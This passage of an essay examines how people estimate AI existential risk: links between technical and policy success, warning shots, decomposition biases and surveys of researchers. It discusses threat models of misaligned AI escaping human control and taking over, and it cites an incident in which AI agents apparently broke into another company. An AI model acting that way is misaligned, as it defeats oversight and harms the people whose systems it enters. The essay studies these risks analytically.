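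The correlation between technical and policy success matters less when either is very likely or very unlikely. If technical work had a 50% chance of success and policy only 5%, the risk that both fail would have to lie between 45% and 50%. People who are nearly certain that technical work will fail, or that it will succeed, can ignore the correlation almost entirely.

It is harder to establish whether the correlation is positive or negative than how large it could be. Shared causes tend to make it positive. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner argue that short timelines and the race between developers leave little time for alignment research, while regulation arrives late and deals mostly with privacy and intellectual property. A slower race would help both alignment and regulation. Soares's low opinion of civilization's competence also points to a positive correlation, since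 it covers both laboratories and parliaments. Omar's view implies a negative correlation, because he expects governments to act more strictly when the engineering goes badly.

### How each kind of success can help the other

Policy can give engineers more time and make developers use safety methods they would otherwise skip. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a licensing system under which a laboratory could release a model only after an assessment of its dangerous capabilities. They also suggest that people might live more peacefully with AI systems by giving them rights and treating them as partners. If so, legislation could contribute directly to alignment in the undemanding sense that Cappelen and colleagues use.

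This help lowers the risk only when policy falls short, because policy that succeeds completely has already prevented the catastrophe. In the first table, policy fails in 80 futures. Suppose that in half of these, governments agree on a pause that collapses after ten years, and the extra time raises the engineers' chance of success from 50% to 60%. Catastrophes in those 40 futures then fall from 20 to 16, and the overall risk falls from 40% to 36%. A forecaster who asked only whether policy would prevent a catastrophe would record the pause as a failure and miss this benefit.

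Researchers could also make less technical progress during a pause than its length suggests. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes. If AI safety similarly depends on experience with working systems, a strict ban would deprive researchers of some of the evidence they need.

Technical tools can help policy in return, above all by making rules verifiable. A government has little reason to give up AI research if it can't check whether its rivals have done the same. Large models need specialized chips that are scarce and very hard to manufacture, and Cappelen and colleagues point to proposals for monitoring these chips so that governments could restrict their use worldwide. Monitoring chips wouldn't align the models that run on them, but it could make a ban more likely to hold if alignment has failed, which is when a ban matters.

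Visible technical failure may help policy too. In AI governance, a "warning shot" is an event, usually short of existential harm, that persuades society to act. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments are often reactive and find it hard to justify rules against a risk that nobody has seen. After a warning shot, campaigners could ask them to respond to a demonstrated failure instead of a forecast. *Warning shots*, another post, also counts milder events, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It argues that such events can draw the attention of people who would care about the danger if they understood it.

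If this works, policy becomes more likely to succeed when technical work is going badly, which moves the table towards negative correlation and lowers the risk. But a suitable accident has to occur and then lead to effective action. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to such action. If the chances were 50% for the accident and 20% for effective action after it, this path to a ban would have only a 10% chance of working.

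### The Crucial Scenario

Technical work can also make policy less likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment called the Crucial Scenario. In 2030, an AI system becomes capable of destroying a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development. By 2040, laboratories have built a more powerful system that can get past the old technology, and it destroys humanity. Without the safety technology, the first system would have destroyed the city, but the shock might have led to a ban that saved everyone else.

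In this scenario, the safety technology works in 2030 but no longer works in 2040. In the meantime, it has made a ban less likely in a future where technical work eventually fails. If such work lowered the chance of policy success after technical failure from 20% to 10%, the risk in the example would rise from 40% to 45%.

Cappelen and colleagues call this a hidden opportunity cost of safety research, but they limit the claim. The cost is hard to estimate because it depends on how likely an accident is to cause a ban and how much survival depends on bans. It also has to be weighed against the harm the accident would do and the benefits people would get from AI before a ban. The argument doesn't imply that engineers should let accidents happen, because preventing any particular accident may make almost no difference to the chance of a ban.

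Cappelen and colleagues propose "accident leveraging", which means working to make it more likely that an accident, if one occurs, leads to a ban on dangerous research. They think people who take this strategy seriously may have reason to prefer liability to licensing, because liability prevents fewer accidents. Licensing is meant to stop dangerous products before release, whereas liability lets companies release them but makes them pay for any damage. They also recommend holding the whole industry responsible after an accident, instead of blaming a few bad companies.

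The preference for liability seems the weakest part of the proposal. It would give up some protection against accidents in return for an uncertain political effect, and the threat of large payments might make companies careful enough to prevent the accidents anyway. Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge that a near-accident could be enough to bring about a ban. The attack in the Crucial Scenario, in which a machine almost destroys a city, is a near-accident, so the story works only if the public doesn't hear about it or doesn't care. Requiring laboratories to report such events could preserve much of the warning without a city being destroyed.

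Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, develop a more general version of the worry. They imagine a climber who is bound to fall eventually. Better equipment lets him climb higher, so his first fall does more damage. They argue that safety measures may likewise let AI grow more powerful before its first serious failure.

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" discusses three replies to the argument that safety measures make the first failure worse. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators want to limit the damage when a failure comes, as a net or a cushion would protect a falling climber. Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse but deny that this settles whether the measures are worthwhile.

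The optimists' reply also applies to the Crucial Scenario, which assumes that ten more years of safety work produce nothing that can stop the system of 2040. A technology that protected a city in 2030 might be an early version of one that works later. How likely this is depends on whether safety methods can keep ahead of new abilities, which is also what Cappelen and colleagues and defenders of oversight disagree about.

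Another objection is that people might not respond well to a warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls it a fantasy that a large enough shock would suddenly make the world behave sensibly. It compares AI with COVID-19 and argues that the response to a clear warning might be minimal or backfire disastrously. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that a disaster warns people only if they already understand what it would mean. The post also calls it callous to hope for disasters.

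A warning may also come too late, or never. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* calls a warning shot convincing if it makes more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. It points out that humanity could pass a point of no return before then, perhaps while people were still happy with AI. *Warning shots* argues that comparisons with other dangers are misleading because a single AI incident could kill everyone, and a smaller one might not come first.

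These objections weaken the Crucial Scenario. If accidents seldom lead to effective bans, preventing an accident barely reduces the chance that policy succeeds, and the case for protecting the city becomes much stronger. But the objections also weaken the hope that policy will make up for technical failure. Someone who expects governments to ignore or mishandle warnings should move away from the left side of the table, where policy is most likely to succeed after technical alignment has failed.

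### Putting the links into a model

A Bayesian network can show why two outcomes tend to occur together, which a correlation coefficient can't. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It needs many more estimates than a correlation coefficient because each effect has a table of conditional probabilities, with one row for every combination of its causes' states.

A specialist in reasoning under uncertainty entered one network of this kind for a prize on AI forecasts. It contains eleven propositions about catastrophe from misaligned AI. Five have no causes within the network, including the proposition that a workable design for a sufficiently capable AI will exist by 2070, which has a 65% chance. The other six depend on these five and on one another.

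Two of the six are that the AI has misaligned goals and that it can escape human control. Both require a workable design. Given such a design, each has an 80% chance if the people who install the AI understand too little about the system they are putting it into, and a 60% chance otherwise. In the network, the chance that they understand too little is 40%. Overall, each has a probability of about 44%. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance that both are true, but the chance in the network is 31%. The product is too low because it ignores their shared causes, mainly the need for a workable design, which it counts twice.

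Another part of the network links people's incentives to whether they can see the danger, much as policy is linked to visible failure. If people can't recognise that an AI is misaligned and beyond their control, there is an 80% chance that they will have an incentive to build and deploy it, compared with 1% if they can. If such an AI is feasible to build and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the network's other tables imply about a 73% chance of catastrophe when the danger is hidden and 6% when people can see it. Some risk remains even when the danger is visible because someone might deploy the AI by mistake or with bad intentions. In this model, better tools for understanding AI can greatly reduce the risk by changing what people choose to do, even if the tools don't correct the AI's goals.

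The network's estimate of overall risk is 1.7% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.5% by 2100. These totals deserve less weight than the network's structure, because the modeller claims no expertise in AI and calls the numbers for incentives speculative. The network also has no separate proposition for a law or treaty, so anyone studying policy would have to add one and estimate its effect on everything it influences. The table for catastrophe already has 32 rows, one for each combination of its five true-or-false causes.

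### Where extra effort reduces the risk most

For two of the imaginary forecasters in Cappelen and colleagues' paper, the alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan, the risk would fall most if the route they already favour became one percentage point more likely to succeed. If the routes are independent, an extra point on any route's chance of success removes one-hundredth of the risk that would remain if that route had no chance. The alignment fan's risk would be 43.2% without alignment and 27% without a ban, so an extra point for alignment lowers it by 0.43 percentage points and an extra point for a ban by 0.27. The cultural plateau fan's risk would be 59.9% without alignment and 68.4% without a ban, so an extra point for a ban lowers it more.

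A donor also needs to know what each point costs. Suppose $100 million would buy either one extra point on alignment or two on a ban. By the alignment fan's estimates, the first would reduce the risk by 0.43 points and the second by 0.54, so the ban would be the better choice even though alignment is more likely to succeed. In general, the alignment fan should pay for the ban whenever a point on it costs less than about 63% as much as a point on alignment. The cultural plateau fan should pay for alignment whenever a point on it costs less than about 88% as much as a point on the ban.

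The chance that an approach will succeed is a poor guide to how much extra work or money would improve that chance. Alignment might have good prospects because many talented people already work on it, so another researcher might add very little. Governments might not act on a ban until a large majority supported it, so the first million dollars of campaigning might achieve almost nothing while a later million changed the outcome.

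The calculation should also include how work on one route affects the other. For the alignment fan, raising the chance that oversight succeeds by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.36 points, while lowering the chance that a ban succeeds by one point raises it by 0.27. Accident prevention of the kind in the Crucial Scenario would therefore increase the total risk only if each point gained for oversight lowered the ban's chance by more than about 1.3 points. For the cultural plateau fan, who relies more on a ban, the limit is about 0.8. Cappelen and colleagues don't estimate this effect, so their argument doesn't show whether safety research comes close to either limit.

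### What a lower risk is worth

The value of each point depends on how a catastrophe compares with what AI could offer if it went well. *The Economics of p(doom)* approaches this through an imaginary planner who makes decisions for the benefit of humanity. The planner measures wellbeing with the function

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level and θ measures aversion to risk. At θ = 1 the function becomes the logarithm of C, which grows without limit as people get richer. Above 1 it has a ceiling. With θ = 1.5, wellbeing at any moment can never exceed 2, however large the economy becomes, so faster growth can do little to compensate for a chance of extinction.

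This assumption greatly affects how much risk the planner would accept. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. With θ = 1.5, the planner would develop AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a chance of up to 45%.

Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI development and ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make it safe. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1) and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If the chance of immediate extinction were only 1%, with another 1% chance that an initially aligned AI caused extinction 50 years later, the planner would still give up about 25%. They calculate these amounts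 only for θ = 1. At higher values, the planner would either refuse to develop AI or give up almost everything to avoid extinction. They conclude that humanity invests far too little in AI safety and alignment research.

The figure of 87.5% is less extreme than it sounds, because the planner pays it out of an economy that grows by 30% a year. After about seven years, the remaining 12.5% would already equal today's consumption. The figure also depends on where subsistence lies. In the logarithmic case, the share of consumption that the planner keeps is

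e^(−p(log C₀ + g/ρ))

where p is the risk, C₀ is today's consumption, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. With p = 0.1 and g/ρ = 10, the published answer implies that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which seems far too high. A ratio of 50 would reduce the willingness to pay from 87.5% to about 75%. That is still far more than any society spends on AI safety, so the conclusion survives the correction.

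Willingness to pay is an upper limit on what safety is worth, but it doesn't measure the chance that spending the money would achieve safety. It also differs between technical work and policy, because successful alignment would let people enjoy the faster growth, while a permanent ban would give it up. Faced with a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner with logarithmic utility would pay heavily for alignment but would rather take the risk than accept a ban. With θ = 1.5, the planner would choose the ban. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, because most estimates of individuals' risk aversion are in that range, but they warn that attitudes to ordinary gains and losses may not carry over to human extinction.

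## Experiments on how splitting a question changes the answer

The models discussed so far use probabilities as inputs, and most of those come from asking people. People's answers depend on how the question divides the subject into parts, as psychologists have shown with questions about cars and hospital patients.

### Cars that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how the choice of branches affects people's estimates. They asked students to estimate, for every 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car wouldn't start, how many delays came from each cause. One group saw a tree with six named causes and a seventh branch for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees that each left out three of the named causes. The researchers told everyone that the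 named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers, shown here as percentages:

| Cause | Full tree | Without starting system, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
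| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Consistent figure for "all other" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 delays to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. When those branches were missing, all 39 should have moved to "all other problems", but only about six (16%) did. With the other short tree, students moved about 15 of 53 (28%). They assigned the rest to the causes they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a short tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they presented it as two branches instead of one.

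Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made the same mistake. They gave "all other problems" 21.5% when consistency required 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing branches' probability to "all other problems", while the students moved 16% for the same branches. However, the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people.

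*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, a later experiment, tested several explanations and found that the main one was availability, meaning that people give too little weight to causes the tree doesn't bring to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to made the problem worse. These experiments don't show which tree produces the most accurate answers, because the "consistent" figures come from what other students said, not from records of real breakdowns.

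### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

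P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of A, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its support. In an invented example, "humanity survives" has a support of 4 and "AI destroys humanity" has a support of 6, so the judged chance of survival is 40%. If a list of survival routes raised the support for survival to 9, that chance would rise to 60%. If a list of possible disasters instead raised the support for destruction to 12, the chance of survival would fall to 25%. The same person could therefore give very different answers without learning anything new about AI.

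Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others saw the same list with appendicitis and two more diagnoses added. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from doctors with the short list.

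In another experiment, 52 doctors at Tel Aviv University read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor judged only one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the total should be 100%. Every group's average was also too high compared with published medical data. But when the researchers asked medical students in Toronto about only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people neglect alternatives that the question leaves unspecified, rather than simply overestimating whatever they are asked about.

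If one group estimates the chance of a lasting AI ban, another the chance of an AI catastrophe and a third the chance of any other outcome, the three averages may well add up to more than 100%. Asking everyone to divide 100% among the outcomes would correct the total, but their answers would still depend on which outcomes the list named, as they did with the cars.

Unpacking an event can also lower the probability people give it. Across six studies, *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found that extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. It suggests that people find a complicated description harder to process and take this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. Naming only improbable examples can also lower the estimate. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz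 and colleagues) reports that even when a question has only two possible answers, their probabilities sometimes add up to more than 100% and sometimes to less. When researchers asked some people whether alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others whether petrol freezes at a lower temperature than alcohol, the average probabilities added up to less than 100%.

Most of these experiments used everyday, medical or engineering questions, and none used questions about AI. They therefore can't show how large the effect is in forecasts of AI risk, or even that it always has the same direction. A list of routes to survival could make survival seem much more likely to a member of the public who had never considered chip monitoring or a scientific plateau. Alignment researchers already know the standard routes, and on Redden and Frederick's account a long list might make survival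 seem less likely to them.

### Long lists of routes and long chains of steps

If the usual unpacking effect applies, a model that lists many survival routes will make survival look too likely. The pessimist in Cappelen and colleagues' paper gives each of four routes a 10% chance of success if the earlier ones have failed, which makes the chance of survival 34%. If somebody split each route in two and the pessimist again answered 10% every time, the chance of survival would rise to 57% (1 − 0.9^8). To keep it at 34%, the pessimist would have to cut each answer to about 5%, and the students' answers about cars suggest that people don't adjust nearly enough. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this way of inflating a probability, and one market on the prediction website Manifold includes a warning to traders about it.

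A long list of steps towards catastrophe has the opposite effect. For ten equally likely steps to give a 50% chance of catastrophe, each needs a probability of about 93%. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% will end up with at most 11%. Soares had this worry about Carlsmith's six premises.

The psychological evidence for the second effect is weaker. In the car and hospital experiments, people divided a category into alternatives, any one of which was enough, whereas in a chain, every step has to happen. The two are related, though, because catastrophe is avoided if any step fails, so a forecaster who reads ten premises is in effect reading a list of ten ways to survive.

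### The multiple stage fallacy

The multiple stage fallacy is Yudkowsky's name for the error of making something look improbable by dividing it into many steps. His example, in a text reproduced in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Trump won it, although the chance of all six happening would have been less than 2% if each had a 50% chance.

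One surprising result doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. A better argument is that accurate step probabilities can be high. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, this meant roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. Without the market, such numbers might have sounded overconfident. Yudkowsky argues that people who refuse to give high probabilities can push any event's probability towards zero by adding stages, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so.

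Another cause of the error is forgetting that each probability must assume that all the earlier steps have happened. If the jelly beans in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, with equal chances, the probability of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one-third, because a first blue bean shows that the rest are blue too. Someone who forgets this would multiply one-third by itself 100 times and get a number close to zero. Similarly, if misaligned AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people would have learned that companies and governments were worse at preventing disasters than they had hoped. A forecaster who doesn't account for this will underestimate the probability that society then fails to recover.

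Defenders of decomposition reply that multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer if the inputs are right, however many steps there are. Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chances of cryonics as an egregious case. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman accepts that people can misuse the method. But a shorter argument can hide its steps, as Carlsmith replied to Soares.

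The more persuasive part of the defence is that decomposition shows where people disagree. It showed that Carlsmith and Soares differed most about what would happen after deployment. A health economist found something similar in a 2022 survey of 42 readers of websites that often discuss AI risk. The 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave answers close to everyone else's on most steps, including the difficulty of alignment. The large difference was over whether humanity could stop a misbehaving AI from taking over. Non-experts put the chance of failure at about one in two, and the experts put it at about three in four. This step accounted for almost all of the gap between the groups' overall estimates. Such comparisons may still be useful if a bias lowers everyone's total, provided that it affects both groups in roughly the same way.

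### How to average people who disagree

The economist ran the survey for an essay competition held by a charitable fund. The essay's headline figure was about a 1.6% risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. To calculate it, a computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. Each result was the forecast of an imaginary person who might agree with one respondent about alignment and with another about containment. The method followed earlier work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no alien civilizations.

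About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% of them were 50% or higher. This skew comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Six steps at 60% give a total of 4.7%. Changing one step to 10% cuts the total to 0.8%, but changing it to 100% only raises it to 7.8%, so one low answer can lower the total by a larger factor than one high answer can raise it. Most results are therefore small, and a few large ones pull the arithmetic mean, here about 9.6%, far above the typical result.

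The figure of 1.6% is a different average, the geometric mean of odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 2% is odds of 1 to 49. To combine two forecasts of 2% and 50%:

- The arithmetic mean is (2% + 50%) / 2 = 26%.
- The geometric mean of odds is √(1/49 × 1/1) = 1/7. Odds of 1 to 7 are a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%.

Lowering a forecast from 2% to 0.02% barely changes the arithmetic mean but has a larger effect on the geometric mean. A single forecast of 0% also makes the geometric mean zero. The economist had to replace answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%.

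The right average depends on what the two numbers represent. If they are forecasters' opinions on the same question, there are good reasons to use the geometric mean, and commenters on the essay pointed to two large comparisons in which it was more accurate. But suppose a coin toss decides whether people live in a world with a 2% risk or one with a 50% risk. The chance of catastrophe is then exactly 26%. A bet that pays $80 if catastrophe happens and costs $20 if it doesn't would gain $6 on average, but someone who used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 12.5%, would expect to lose $7.50 and turn it down.

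The essay treats its simulated results as possible worlds and concludes that humanity probably lives in one with a risk below 3%. The overall risk would then be the arithmetic mean of the results, 9.6%. If the results are only opinions, 1.6% may be a fair summary of them, but the world isn't likely to be safe just because half of the opinions are low. The economist replied that both averages are incomplete summaries and that the whole distribution matters more. That is reasonable, but if the results are opinions, their distribution still doesn't show how likely each level of risk is.

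Mixing answers from different people causes a separate problem. One commenter imagined an optimist who gives each of six steps 10% and a pessimist who gives each 99%. The pessimist's total is 94% and the optimist's is one in a million. There are 64 ways to choose an answer from one or the other at each step, and 57 of them produce a risk below 1%, even though half of the people surveyed think catastrophe is almost certain. Real respondents were less consistent than this, but the economist checked the effect by multiplying each person's own answers:

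| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers reduced the arithmetic mean by nearly half. The choice of average made a larger difference, changing the result by a factor of six or more in each row. The same survey of 42 people can therefore yield an estimate of 1.6% or 17%, depending on whether the answers are mixed and which average is used.

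## Surveys that ask about technical failure

Some researchers have asked for the probability of technical failure directly, without dividing it into steps. The closest attempt dates from May 2021, when a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI, most of them at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, or research centres at Oxford and Berkeley. Of these, 44 replied. Their numbers are now mostly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT, but their comments are still useful because many respondents explained how they had interpreted the questions.

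### Two questions about a lost future

Both questions were about the probability that the future will be worth "drastically less than it could have been", but each specified a different cause.

| Cause of the loss | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1: humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Question 2: AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | 30% | 40% |

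Individual answers to each question ranged from about 2% to 98%.

A note under the questions set a standard for "enough" research. Respondents were to imagine a world like this one except for a huge effort on technical safety. Well before anyone builds human-level AI, 10,000 of the best researchers spend 200 subjective years on the problem (two million researcher-years). According to the note, this might be possible if computers could emulate human brains, but respondents were to assume that the technology changed nothing else. A loss counts under question 1 only if the future would have gone much better with that effort.

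This standard affected people's answers. One person who tried the questions before the results came out gave 2.5% for question 1, then raised it to 4% after reading the note. The same person doubted that 10,000 researchers would keep to technical work for 200 years, expecting them to notice soon that the biggest remaining problems were political or moral.

The respondents' comments, paraphrased here, give several reasons for the gap between the two questions.

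| Question 1 | Question 2 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 66% | Developers may apply a solution badly or not at all, safe AI may always be less capable and lose out to competitors, or alignment may be impossible |
| 20% | 90% | Technical research is necessary, but much else has to go right as well |
| 10% | 12% | The people who build the AI may not do what the research recommends |
| 25% | 30% | A civilization that made such an effort would also be willing to accept less competitive AI |
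| 10% | 5% | A large enough research effort might also repair failures of coordination |
| 68% | 63% | Question 1 includes cases where enough research exists but other people ignore it |

For the first respondent, at least 40 of the 66 percentage points come from futures in which AI misbehaves and more research would not have prevented the bad outcome. A government might still prevent some of these futures by forcing developers to use a known method.

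The last respondent counted unused research as a technical failure, while the third did not. Another, who answered 15% and 30%, found it unclear whether the 10,000 researchers would build the AI themselves or only give a blueprint to the builders, who might not follow it. If the researchers built it themselves, this respondent's answer to question 1 would rise to about 30%. The answers to these seemingly technical questions depend on who controls the technology and how much competition they face.

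### Why 20% failure doesn't mean 80% success

The median answer to question 1 was 20%, but this does not mean that these researchers gave technical work an 80% chance of success. A hypothetical respondent shows why.

| Kind of future | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Technical work makes powerful AI safe | 40 |
| The future goes well for another reason, such as a ban | 25 |
| There is a drastic loss that the huge research effort would have prevented | 20 |
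| There is a drastic loss that even this effort would not have prevented | 15 |

This person answers question 1 with 20%, yet expects technical work to succeed in only 40 futures. The 80 futures outside that 20% also include some that a ban saved and some in which no amount of research would have helped. Someone who thought alignment was impossible, and that research could do nothing else to improve the future, would answer 0%. Subtracting that answer from 100% would give a 100% chance of success, even though this person holds the most pessimistic view of alignment.

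If D is a drastic loss in the real world and D* is a drastic loss in the world with the huge effort, question 1 asks for

P(D and not D*)

The answer estimates the benefit still available from more research, so it is closer to how much technical work could raise the chance of survival than to the chance that the work succeeds. A high answer can even be a reason for optimism about the engineering, because it implies that people could find a solution if enough of them worked on the problem.

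Subtracting the answer to question 2 doesn't work either, because the result would include futures in which nobody builds powerful AI and would count an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant as a success. One respondent also had trouble with the phrase "less than it could have been". A future in which AI never becomes advanced might fall far short of the best possible one, which on a literal reading could count as AI not doing what people wanted. This respondent answered 50%, but would have given about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading.

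### A broader event with a lower probability

Nine months earlier, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had questioned a similar group for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. One of the organisers later reported the answers on overall risk in an online discussion comparing the two surveys.

| | August 2020 | May 2021, question 2 |
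|---|---|---|
| Event | Any existential catastrophe due to AI | Drastic loss of value because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended |
| Replies | 75 of 135 | 44 of about 117 |
| Respondents from MIRI, among those who gave an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |
| Way of answering | Choice from a list | Any number |
| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |

The 2020 event is much broader. It also includes war, deliberate misuse, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently short of its potential. An event can't be less probable than one it includes, so the 2020 figures should be higher, yet they are lower. The respondents weren't all the same people, so each individual may have been consistent, but two samples from one small field shouldn't differ this much by chance.

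MIRI employees made up a larger share of respondents than in the 2020 survey, which could account for most of the difference between the means. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a mean of 80% for question 2, compared with 28% for the 22 who named another employer. If MIRI's share of these 27 people had been as small as in the 2020 survey, their mean would have been about 29%, only six percentage points above the 2020 result.

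The presence of MIRI staff doesn't account for the medians. Among the 22 people from other organisations, the median was 26%, still far above 10%. Seventeen respondents gave no employer, and their mean was 45%, so some of them may also have been MIRI staff. The 2021 survey's organiser also worked at MIRI and had just argued in a public discussion that the risk was high, which may have attracted people who agreed or influenced their answers. But the organiser had previously predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a risk similar to the one in question 1 above 10%. Among respondents who named one of those organisations and did technical or strategic research, 11 of 19 (58%) gave an answer above 10%. A sample made up mainly of people who agreed with the organiser would probably have come closer to the prediction.

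The answer format may explain part of the remaining difference. In 2020, respondents chose from a list of 33 probabilities that began at 0.0001%. Fourteen of the options were below 10%, only two were above 90%, and the middle option was 20%. A list like this can make small probabilities seem normal. The wording also differed. "Drastically less than it could have been" seems milder than "existential catastrophe", although the two surveys used these phrases for much the same outcome, and some respondents may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition.

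Clarke and colleagues also described five catastrophe scenarios and asked how likely each would be if a catastrophe happened. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned systems gaining control of the future, and the median respondent gave these a combined probability of 50%. War and deliberate misuse each had a median between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had 20%. On these figures, a large part of the risk would remain even if AI reliably pursued its owners' goals. The respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as a probability for a fair die).

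One survey result from 2020 approximates the baseline in which nobody works to reduce AI risk. Respondents estimated the risk if effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists (loosely connected movements that have funded much of the work on AI risk) did nothing more about AI safety or governance. Under this condition, the median estimate rose from 10% to 25% and the mean from 23% to 32%. On average, respondents therefore expected these movements' future work to reduce the risk by about nine percentage points, though many of them belonged to the movements and had reason to think well of that work. Because the question combined safety with governance, the answers don't show how much of the reduction respondents attributed to each.

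A more recent survey in the same circles gave higher medians than the one in 2020. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The increase may reflect growing alarm, but the organisers chose whom to invite, and people concerned enough to attend might have given high answers in 2020 as well.

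### What random assignment shows about wording

Much larger surveys cover AI researchers in general, most of whom don't work on safety. The research project AI Impacts has run four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction.

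| Event | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |

The last event is part of the first, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Differences between respondents can't explain this gap, because the wordings were randomly assigned. The result fits support theory, because the third wording brings to mind a specific cause, loss of control. A similar effect may help explain the puzzle of 2020 and 2021, if mentioning AI that disobeys its deployers raised safety researchers' estimates.

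The effect is probably smaller than the doubled median suggests. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until half of them give at least 10%, and then jumps. Grace and colleagues report that the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% across the three questions and a fourth about the overall value of the future. Only the wording about control exceeded 50%.

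The mean for the first wording was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. In the journal version of the paper, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

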